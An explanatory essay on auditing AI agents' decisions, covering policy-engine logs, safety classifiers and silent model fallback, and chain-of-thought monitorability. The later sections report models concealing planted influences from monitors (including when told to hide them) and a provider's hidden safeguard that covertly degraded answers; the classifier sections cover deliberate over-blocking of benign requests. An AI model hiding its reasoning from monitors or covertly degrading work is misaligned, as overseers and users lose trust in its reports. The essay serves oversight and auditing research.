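Researchers in runtime enforcement, a field of computer science, have studied for two decades what a monitor should guarantee when it changes a program's behaviour. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, gives the two usual requirements. A sound enforcer always enforces the given property. A transparent enforcer intervenes only when necessary, so it leaves a well-behaved system's behaviour unchanged. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an engine that blocks everything may well be sound.

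If the engine is transparent, meaning that it never changes compliant behaviour, then any difference between the proposed action and the executed action indicates a violation. An investigator could compare the two in the log to find where the agent broke a rule, although this inference can fail in several ways.

The formal definition of transparency requires a monitor to leave a system's behaviour unchanged only if the system satisfies the property being enforced. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2022) shows why this is weak, using the example of a server that must answer each request once and then log it. A faulty server sometimes answers twice. One monitor correctly suppresses the second answer, but then also suppresses every later output, including correct log entries. The monitor still counts as transparent because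 the faulty server violates the property. The paper therefore adds a stricter requirement, eventual transparency, under which the monitor must leave the system alone once the rest of the system's behaviour satisfies what remains of the property.

MI9's tool restrictions could produce the same pattern. If an engine removes the refund tool after the blocked refund of 450, it will also stop a later refund of 100, even though no limit on refund amounts forbids it.

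Even eventual transparency does little to protect the harmless actions of a language-model agent. Both definitions concern everything the system could do from a given point, and an agent that has broken no rule so far might still propose something forbidden on its next step. Strictly speaking, such an agent never satisfies the property, so neither definition covers it. The investigator needs a guarantee about individual actions, that the engine will not block or change an action if the path so far, including that action, breaks no rule.

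An engine may also observe too little to provide such a guarantee. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) analyses a guard that observes only part of the world. To be safe, the guard should accept an action only if the action would be acceptable in every situation consistent with what the guard observes. If it can't distinguish an acceptable situation from an unacceptable one, it has to refuse in both. Suppose a member of staff approved the 450 refund by telephone and nobody recorded the approval. The payment complied with the shop's policy, but the engine would be right to block it. Alglave and Cousot point out that refusing an unresolved case is a precaution and doesn't establish that any check failed.

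A rule's wording can also cover actions that the rule was not meant to catch. The 58 harmless programs that AgentSpec flagged matched the rules as written. If "violation" means a match with the rule's text, an investigator can still infer a violation from the flag, but learns little about whether the agent did anything dangerous.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking all actions when the engine is unavailable, at least where regulation requires guarantees. A timeout will then block an action even though no rule has run.

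The engine may also have influenced an action that it allowed unchanged. For example, the shop's offer of store credit went out exactly as the agent proposed it, but the agent may have proposed it because of the earlier block.

### The refund in Cedar

Amazon developed Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, and uses it in AgentCore Policy, a service that checks agents' tool calls at a gateway before they reach the tool. A request to Cedar specifies who is acting, the action, the resource it affects, and a context that can hold facts such as an amount. Each rule either permits or forbids, and Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Along with the decision, Cedar returns a list of the rules that determined it, which its documentation calls "determining policies".

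The shop could write its limit as a permission:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"complaints",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 200 };
```

A refund of 450 does not match the rule, and if no other rule permits it, Cedar denies it by default. The list of determining policies is then empty, as it would also be if the shop had never allowed this agent to issue refunds or if someone had entered the wrong agent in the rule. The investigator also cannot apply the but-for test by removing a rule, because the refund was denied for lack of a rule permitting it. She would learn more if the shop also logged the permit rules that covered the same action and the condition in each rule that the refund did not meet.

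Alternatively, the shop could permit all refunds and add an exception:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount > 200 }
unless { context.staffApproved };
```

Now the record names the limit, and removing that rule would let the payment through. But suppose the shop has a second forbid rule, against cash refunds to accounts less than 30 days old, and the customer opened hers last week. Both rules match. Removing either one leaves the other, so neither passes the but-for test, just as with the rule and the classifier earlier. The results for four possible sets of rules are as follows:

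| Rules in force | Decision on 450 | Determining policies | Result after removing one forbid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit up to 200 | Deny | None | There is none to remove |
| Permit all; forbid above 200 without approval | Deny | The limit | Allow |
| Permit all; forbid above 200 without approval; forbid for new accounts | Deny | The limit and the new-account rule | Deny |
| Permit up to 200; forbid above 200 without approval | Deny | The limit | Deny, by default |

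The last row is the easiest to misread because the record contains exactly one rule, but the refund would have failed even without it. When a forbid rule blocks an action, Cedar's list doesn't show whether any permit rule also matched, so a reader can't tell the second row from the fourth using the list alone.

Cedar at least evaluates every rule and lists all the forbid rules that matched. Other engines, including many network firewalls, check rules in order and stop at the first match. With the rules in the third row, such an engine would report only the limit. The investigator would probably conclude that a manager's approval would have let the payment through, although the new-account rule would still have blocked it.

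More sophisticated designs can have the same fault. MI9 uses priorities to resolve overlapping patterns for the same agent. In Alglave and Cousot's framework, a rejection records one failed check and one reason for it, which the safeguard may select from several valid reasons. Dividing credit among overlapping safeguards is a separate problem that calls for experiments that remove them one at a time and together.

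Cedar skips any rule that it can't evaluate, for example because the amount is missing from the context, and reports the error with its decision. If the skipped rule is a permit, Cedar may deny the refund by default. If it is a forbid, a refund that the shop meant to block may go through. In both cases, investigators lose the explanation if the decision is stored without the errors.

Cedar also evaluates each request independently of earlier ones. If the agent tried three refunds of 150, each would be under the limit and Cedar would allow all three. To prevent this, the shop's own software would have to keep a running total and pass it to Cedar in the context, and the record would have to include that total.

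### What the decision record needs

For the refund, a useful decision record would contain:

- the version of each rule, along with the version of any code or list that its conditions use;
- the inputs as the engine received them, including the shared state and the source of each fact, such as the system that supplied the approval flag;
- every rule that matched, with its score if the engine uses scores, and for a default denial the permit rules that came closest;
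- the result, including the proposed action, the executed action, the message to the agent, and any error or timeout.

The result should also show whether the rule was being enforced. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies in a flag-only mode first, in which the engine logs what each policy would have done but doesn't enforce it. If the log doesn't distinguish the two modes, an investigator may attribute a block to a rule that was only being tested. They also recommend storing the policy version at every step, because a policy change takes effect for all agents at once, possibly in the middle of a run.

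With such a record, an auditor can rerun the engine on the stored inputs, removing one rule at a time to see whether the decision changes. This takes far less computation than rerunning the agent, and the answer is exact if the engine is deterministic. But it only shows whether the engine would have allowed the refund, not what the agent would have done next.

If the agent writes a program and runs it as a single step, the policy engine may register only one action, "run this script", while the script makes dozens of calls. This limit applies however complete the record is. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in an environment that exposes each call as a separate step, but connecting that environment to a policy engine is an unsolved engineering problem.

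### Approval by a person

An approval is also an intervention. The engine pauses the run, and a person decides whether the action goes ahead. Kaptein and colleagues treat this decision as another step in the path, so later rules can check for it. One of their example policies blocks an external action by a high-risk agent if the path so far contains no approval step.

Taken literally, that policy allows too much. If a manager approved a refund of 210 at the start of a run, the policy would also allow a refund of 450 later in the same run. The approval has to apply to one particular call, with its amount and recipient, and it should lapse if either changes. Alglave and Cousot describe the same mistake with a passport application. An agent checks a draft and records that it is ready, and the applicant then edits a required field. The successful check is still in the agent's context, but it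 applies only to the earlier draft.

A good approval entry shows who approved which call and when. If the payment could not have gone ahead without it, the approval also passes the but-for test. The entry doesn't show that the person read anything, however. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who faces "a wall of context under time pressure" may be only a rubber stamp. They add that someone could manipulate an agent into reaching the approval stage through a series of harmless-looking steps, so that the request itself gives no cause for alarm.

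To judge whether the review made a difference, the investigator would need to know what the screen displayed, how long the manager looked at it and how often she refuses requests. If she has approved her last 400 requests, including some she plainly should have refused, her approval worked much like a permit rule with a delay. AgentSpec's tests don't help here because its authors carefully inspected the flagged programs themselves, and a busy manager may be less careful.

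In Sterling's design, a person can also approve a change that breaks an invariant, as long as the decision is in the right format. A complete and accurate log can therefore contain a violation that somebody authorised. The log should record the decision as an override, along with the rule it set aside.

Blocked transfers need the same care because, under a rule like MI9's, a transfer may fail either because the manager refused it or because she didn't respond within 60 seconds. The money may not move in either case, but only in the first did someone decide against the transfer.

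## Safety classifiers that refuse a request or switch the model

In the refund trace, the shop's fraud classifier passed the conversation with a score of 0.12 against a threshold of 0.80. The shop could log both numbers because it ran the classifier itself. The company that supplies its language model probably runs classifiers too, but the shop sees only their effects. The shop also can't look up which rule a blocked request broke, because a classifier learns what to flag from examples.

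### From a score to an intervention

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company screens Fable 5's traffic for cyberattacks. A probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). Traffic the probe flags goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the software blocks the conversation.

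Reduced to one stage, this works like the shop's classifier, with a score and a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A classifier that blocks an innocent debugging question may therefore be working as intended, and a full trace of the block would lead to the developers' choice of margin.

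A flag is also weak evidence about the user. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 1,098 requests, of which 999 would be harmless.

After a classifier flags an exchange, the software can refuse before the model has produced anything, cut the answer off partway, or pass the request to a second model, called a fallback. Developers also train models to decline some requests themselves, and these refusals are ordinary model-written text, often with a reason and sometimes with partial help. When a classifier intervenes, however, the model may have been about to answer or already halfway through. Asking the model why it refused is then pointless, because the refusal came from the software around it.

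The but-for test runs into trouble here too. If the classifier refuses before any output, nobody knows whether the model would have declined anyway.

### What Anthropic's interface returns

Developers reach the models through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out what comes back when a classifier declines one. The response has the status code 200, which on the web means success, so software that watches only for errors will miss it. The fields that matter to an investigator are these:

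- `stop_reason` has the value "refusal".
- `category` names the policy area. The possible values are "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with developing competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning) and "general_harms". The field stays empty if the refusal fits no named category.
- `explanation` is a sentence for people to read. In Anthropic's example it adds nothing to the category, and the wording may change at any time.
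- `model` names the model that produced the message.

By default, the API refuses the request without trying another model. Developers can opt in to a fallback and either name up to three models or leave the choice to Anthropic, which doesn't publish its routing for each model. The response then includes a fallback block that lists the model that declined, the model that took over and the category. The `usage.iterations` field lists every attempt.

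| What happened | Stop reason | Model label | Fallback block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declined in its own words | As for any finished answer | Requested model | None |
| A classifier refused, with no fallback | "refusal" | Requested model | None |
| A classifier refused and a second model answered | As for any finished answer | Second model | Present, with category |
| A later turn went straight to the second model | As for any finished answer | Second model | None |

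The last row results from what Anthropic calls sticky routing. For about an hour after a fallback, requests in the same conversation can go directly to the second model. No classifier has declined anything on such a turn, so the response contains no fallback block and no category. An investigator who wants to know why a different model answered has to find the earlier turn that caused the switch.

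The label can also mislead when the answer is streamed. The first piece names the requested model, but if a classifier stops that model partway, a second model writes the rest. Software that saves only the first label will attribute the whole answer to the requested model. If the answer is not streamed, the response omits what the first model wrote, and only the token counts in `usage.iterations` show that it had started.

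When a request switches from Fable 5 to a fallback model outside the Fable and Mythos family, the API drops Fable 5's earlier reasoning because the fallback model can't read it. If the answer is worse after such a switch, the cause may be the weaker model or the missing reasoning.

In Anthropic's own apps, switching is automatic unless the user turns it off. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. If automatic switching is off, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

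### What the response leaves out

The documented fields do not include the classifier's score, threshold or version, or the passage that triggered it. The missing passage is the most serious gap because Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

Suppose the shop's agent searches the web for a fault in the customer's coffee machine, and one result explains how to break into the machine's software. The supplier's classifier refuses the request, and the refusal appears in the log as "cyber". The label is correct but puzzling to the investigator, because the customer asked about a refund and the agent's instructions don't mention hacking. If the shop saved the search results, she can find the cause by resending the request, removing one item at a time until the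 classifier no longer refuses it.

That only works if the classifier hasn't changed in the meantime. Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier before it redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July. On 6 August it updated the biology classifier on its own platforms, with updates on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms to follow, so for a while the same request could have passed on one platform and failed on another. The result may also depend on the account. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" among the things the company is building into that model's safeguards.

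There is a good reason for some of this secrecy, since an attacker who received a score with every refusal could reword the request and check whether the score fell. Anthropic already charges for refusals in three categories, even when the model has written nothing, to discourage attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. But Anthropic could withhold the score from whoever sent the request and still keep it in its own records.

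### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Anthropic listed classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

The system card described another safeguard, absent from the launch post's list, for requests about "frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure to train large language models. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective in a way the user would not see, without switching to another model. The methods would include modifying the prompt, steering vectors (which push the model's internal activations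 in a chosen direction) or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which trains a small set of additional or existing weights). Fortune (2026) reported the company's estimate that this would affect roughly 0.03 per cent of traffic.

Researchers objected within a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling the policy "appalling". In his own newsletter piece, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepts that Anthropic is entitled to use visible filters, even frustrating ones, but objects to the hidden safeguard.

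The hidden safeguard makes a decision much harder to trace than a refusal does. The customer's log would show the request, an ordinary stop reason, the label "Fable 5" and a poor answer. If Anthropic had modified the prompt, the customer's copy would not match what the model read. If it had used fine-tuning, the model labelled "Fable 5" would have different weights from the usual one. An investigator would most likely attribute the poor answer to the model's limited ability, and would have no records showing that the safeguard was the cause.

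Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to develop because people can probe them, so they have to be robust, while invisible ones can target requests more narrowly, with "very few false positives". It had chosen invisible safeguards to launch quickly, but now called that choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason.

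The point about probing is serious. The claim about false positives is weaker, because users can't report mistakes they can't detect. Only Anthropic could have known how many harmless requests the hidden safeguard degraded.

Later accounts got some of this wrong. WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation, but Anthropic had explicitly contrasted it with the distillation safeguard, which was visible. In a follow-up article, Fortune (2026) wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model for someone building their own AI, which describes the replacement. The original passage applied to Fable 5 in general, without singling out any app or interface.

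The end date is less certain than the start. Anthropic publicly promised the change "starting this week", with the reason codes for automatic fallback on the API to follow a few days later. According to the system card's changelog for 11 June, the company had already updated the safeguard's behaviour. On 12 June it suspended Fable 5 for everyone, because US export controls required it to exclude foreign nationals and it had no reliable way to check nationality. The hidden version was therefore probably active for two or three days. This account relies entirely on Anthropic's statements, because the safeguard's design prevented outsiders from observing it.

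Even the visible version has an unclear purpose. In the system card, Anthropic says it added the safeguard because it worries about speeding up AI development at companies with weaker protections. In its developer documentation, it attributes the same category to commercial terms that restrict help with competing models. Both may be true, but a researcher whose request comes back marked "frontier_llm" can't tell which reason applies.

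### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in February 2026 over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own risk framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity.

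OpenAI disclosed the rerouting in its documentation but did not yet notify every affected user. When it wrote that page, only the newest test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, and OpenAI promised to add notices to its other products within days. Until then, users had to check the request logs to see which model had responded. In a forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one user reported that the model suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. He turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 in the model field.

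This is one user's report, and the reason for the switch can't be determined from a model name alone. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user suspected the company of testing different models on its customers. A category like the one in Anthropic's fallback block would have helped to identify the reason.

The cause could also lie outside the request. OpenAI applied its checks to accounts at the time, and said it planned to move to checking single requests in most cases. Under an account-level check, a harmless request may go to the weaker model because of what the account sent last week. Removing passages from the request one at a time would then not reveal the cause.

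Under OpenAI's current API safeguards, described in *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic exceeds certain thresholds of suspicious activity may temporarily lose access to the model. Its requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. If the customer labels each of its own users with an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. The suspension lasts seven days, and customers can appeal before it ends.

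An error is easier to trace than a silent model switch because it is hard to mistake for an answer, but its cause can still be unclear. For customers whose content OpenAI doesn't retain, the company also checks single requests, and it returns the same error code whether one request looked suspicious or the account had crossed a threshold. These errors did not simply replace rerouting, since the February thread already quotes a rule about the same code for the API, and OpenAI notes that Codex has separate safeguards.

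### How often the classifiers trigger

The published rates come from the companies themselves. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.03 per cent of traffic that Anthropic gave for the hidden safeguard. OpenAI expected its rerouting to affect "a very small portion" of traffic but gave no number.

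A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, which is different from its trigger rate. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers flag harmless requests and says that false positives are lowest in the three categories for which it charges, but it doesn't publish the rates. It reports that its new cyber classifier blocks one bypass technique, which Amazon researchers found, in over 99 per cent of cases. This classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

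### What switching does to test results

Rates on particular kinds of work can be much higher than an average of 5 per cent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports results from several organisations that tested Fable 5 independently. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index. Another, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

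If a second model answers a share *f* of the tasks, the overall score is

S = (1 − f) S₁ + f S₂

where S₁ is the requested model's score on the tasks it answered and S₂ the second model's score on the rest. An evaluator who doesn't know which model answered which task sees only S, and will report it as the ability of the model named on the request.

Switching models can greatly change a benchmark score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18 per cent for Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. When it counted each refusal as a failure, the score was 55.56 per cent, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The gap of 37.62 points consists of correct answers from Opus 4.8. Without labels showing which model answered, about two fifths of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 would have been another model's work. Vals AI's overall index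 fell only from 75.14 to 74.92, so a reader who checked only the index would have missed the difference on GPQA Diamond.

The higher GPQA score measures the performance a customer gets with fallback, and the lower one measures performance without it. Neither measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science, because no outside evaluator could switch the classifiers off. Anthropic could, and it ran the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1 with and without them. Mythos 5, without these classifiers, scored 88 per cent. Fable 5, with them, scored 84.3 per cent, and 20.9 per cent of its attempts fell back to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task. If switching accounts for the entire difference, it lowered the score on the affected attempts by about 18 points.

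Results from tests of agents are harder to attribute to one model, because the switch can happen in the middle of a run. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting software flaws, Anthropic's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. If fallback had been on, a second model would have continued from where the first left off, and the result would have reflected the work of both.

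Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, tried to separate the two models' work. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent where Opus 4.8 had taken over, and 22.0 per cent overall. By the formula above, those figures imply that Opus 4.8 was involved in about 15 per cent of tasks, yet the paper reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent. The two percentages presumably count different things, and anyone reusing the results needs to know what each one counts. The models' results could be separated only because Claude Code, the Anthropic program that ran the agent, logged each switch as an event outside the answer. An evaluator who saved only the answers would have lost that record.

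Refusals without a fallback distort results in the other direction. *Fallbacks*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software, Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero and then looks exactly like a genuine failure. Inspect can stop with an error when a classifier refuses, and it can record which model served each answer. The same page says the API doesn't report the refusal category once a fallback has answered, but Anthropic's current documentation shows the category in the fallback block. Evaluators who rely on the Inspect page may therefore miss a reason that the API now returns.

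## Constraints set by instructions and training, and the model's stated reasons

Software outside the model can log when it blocks a refund or passes a request to a second model, but constraints inside the model leave no such entry. Suppose another customer asks the shop to refund 150 for a broken kettle and adds that she doesn't want to make a fuss. The agent declines, offers store credit, and writes that it was instructed to prefer credit. Because it never proposes the payment, the refund rule has nothing to evaluate, and the fraud classifier doesn't flag the conversation.

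This time the investigator has the agent's stated reason, and the trace confirms that the instruction was in the prompt. But the agent might have declined even without the instruction. Training may have left the model reluctant to pay out a company's money, or the customer's mild tone may have suggested that she would accept credit.

### Constraints that produce no event

A system prompt is the text in which a developer gives a model its standing instructions. Any sentence in it can shift the probability of any word in the reply. A system can log when a rule matches a request, but the sentence about store credit has no matching step to log, so the shop can record only that version 14 of the prompt was present.

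Training is even harder to see. Safety training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it processes text, and the same weights produce every reply. A log can record all of that training only as the model's version number.

Activation steering, one of the methods Anthropic listed for its hidden safeguard in Fable 5, adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations:

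h ← h + αv

Here *h* is the list of activations at some layer, *v* is a direction associated with a concept such as caution, and α sets the strength of the steering. A company could log *v*, α and the layers it changed, but the entry would be the same whether steering had changed the reply completely or not at all.

### Removing the instruction

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) applies a form of the but-for test to a model's input. The researchers take a question and add a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They count the model as relying on this hint only if adding it makes the model switch to the suggested answer.

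The investigator can treat the instruction in the same way. She restores the text that the agent read before its reply, deletes the sentence about store credit, and lets the model answer again. The researchers had the model always choose its most probable next word, so they needed only one answer with the hint and one without. The shop's agent chooses its words partly at random, so she has to repeat each version many times. She can also rewrite the customer's message without the remark about a fuss. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

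| Sentence about credit | Customer's message | Refund declined, out of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Original | 90 |
| Deleted | Original | 80 |
| Kept | Without the remark | 40 |
| Deleted | Without the remark | 10 |

With the original message, the instruction adds only 10 refusals in 100, so the agent would probably have declined this customer anyway. Without her remark, it adds 30. The instruction is to prefer credit where the customer might accept it, and the agent has to judge that from what she writes, so the effect varies with her message.

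If the agent still claims that it was instructed to prefer credit after the investigator has deleted that sentence, she also has evidence that its explanations can be wrong. She should first check that no other sentence in the prompt implies the same preference.

### Why training is harder to remove

In the last row, the agent declines 10 times with neither the instruction nor the remark. Training may be responsible, but the investigator cannot test this by deleting a sentence, because the effects of safety training are spread across the same weights that let the model read the complaint.

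She could compare the model with a version from before its safety training, if the supplier gave her access. That version would probably also be worse at following instructions and using tools, so any difference in refunds could have several causes. Retraining the model without the suspect examples would come closer to deleting a sentence, but only the supplier could do it, at great expense. Steering is much easier to remove, since whoever runs the model can set α to zero without changing anything else.

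An innocent-looking prompt does not rule out an influence from training either. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues from the same year, which found that models' own values covertly bias their answers. In those cases, the influence comes from the model, and the researchers had planted nothing in the input.

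### Whether models mention a planted influence

These tests require time and access, so an investigator may want to read the agent's chain of thought instead, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer, and monitorable if a reader, usually another model, can use it to detect what the model is doing and why.

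*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes research on whether a model's written reasoning discloses an influence from research on whether the answer depends on that reasoning. The agent could write out its reasons for choosing store credit, and base its choice on them, without mentioning the customer's tone.

Researchers measure disclosure by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now well out of date. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. It measured how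 often the chain of thought acknowledged the influence of a hint that had changed the answer. By model, the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By type of hint, it was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same data and got overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another. A strict classifier counts an acknowledgement only if the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer, while a lenient one accepts a mention. For example, "the professor favours B, but I should check" mentions the hint without giving it as a reason for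 the answer.

The customer usually sees only the final answer, which may leave out more than the reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 per cent of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. These figures are rough because the search terms included "source" and "pattern", which can easily appear in a science answer for other reasons. The cases also include any in which the model would have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint.

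Models without public weights also differ in how often they acknowledge hints. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) planted hints in medical questions, and Claude acknowledged the misleading ones in 51 per cent of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

All of these experiments look for an influence that the model failed to mention. With the kettle, the investigator has the opposite worry, that the agent cited an instruction that made no difference. A common way of scoring monitorability doesn't penalise this. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) defines the score as

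score = min(D / R, 1)

*D* is the share of affected outcomes that a monitor, reading the chain of thought, attributes to the planted influence. *R* is the smallest share for which the influence must have been responsible. In the first two rows of the shop's table, the instruction caused at least 10 of the 90 refusals, so *R* is 1/9. The score is 1, the maximum, whether the agent's reasoning cites the instruction as the cause of 10 refusals or all 90, although in the second case the instruction may have made no difference to up to 80 of them.

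### A developer's prompt that hid the influence

Duzan and Stickland's experiments come closer to the shop's situation, because their planted influences were mostly remarks like the customer's. The researchers gave seven models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and recorded each model's preference. Then they added a passing remark against the preferred option, for instance that people had criticised the airline's labour practices. Depending on the model, between 31 and 53 per cent of choices switched. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the chain of thought and judged whether the remark had influenced the choice. The researchers told the monitor exactly which remark to look for, which an investigator wouldn't know, but it still detected the influence in only 16 per cent of the switches.

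The user's remark was casual in the first version, and nobody asked the model to hide it. In a second version, the user told the model to act on the remark and hide that it had done so. Detection rose to 62 per cent, because models tended to write about the instruction in their reasoning.

The researchers also added a sentence that a well-meaning developer might put in a system prompt, telling the model to focus on practical factors such as price and timing rather than background details. The models switched almost as often as before, but detection fell to 5 per cent. A developer who added that sentence and then read the reasoning could easily conclude that the bias had gone. Similarly, if the shop told its agent to decide by policy and ignore the customer's tone, the agent might cite policy more often while the tone still affected its decisions.

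The results varied a great deal between the four kinds of task. The table gives the share of changed answers or ratings in which the monitor detected the influence:

| Task | Influence in passing | Order to use and conceal it | In passing, with a developer's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 16% | 62% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% | 25% |
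| Hard questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 5% for six models, 75% for the seventh | 60% | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 93% | 94% | 57% |

The last row shows that models sometimes disclose an influence readily without being told to. The shop can't assume that any rate from these experiments applies to refunds, so it would have to measure its own agent.

For the three Claude models in the study, the monitor read only a summary of the reasoning, because Anthropic's interface doesn't return the full text. Some of the missing influences may therefore have been in the full text, but a customer's investigator would also have to work from the summary.

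### The September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra

Newer models don't necessarily disclose more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, but the decline also appeared in ordinary tests.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most of the decline in the ordinary tests came from shorter chains of thought, which were sometimes nearly empty. When the chains of thought were longer, most of the difference between Astra and Sol disappeared. The difference persisted in a few tests, including one on health questions that involved a patient's opinion. In that test, the planted influence shifted Astra's answers overall, but the chain of thought contained a rationale that looked independent of it.

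On the same health test, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's. This complicates the lesson from Young's experiments, where the answer usually disclosed less than the reasoning, so an investigator should read both the reasoning and the answer.

OpenAI says it is still investigating, and that the results show the need for auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that some outside experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a looped Transformer, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged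 the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

### The case for using stated reasons

An explanation can leave things out and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what it will do next. In one task, a model judged from a short profile whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the benefit as

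NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the observer's errors that explanations remove. If the observer is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 9 of every 30 errors, and NSG is 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, NSG ranged from 0.11 to about 0.37. A model's own explanations helped the observer more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

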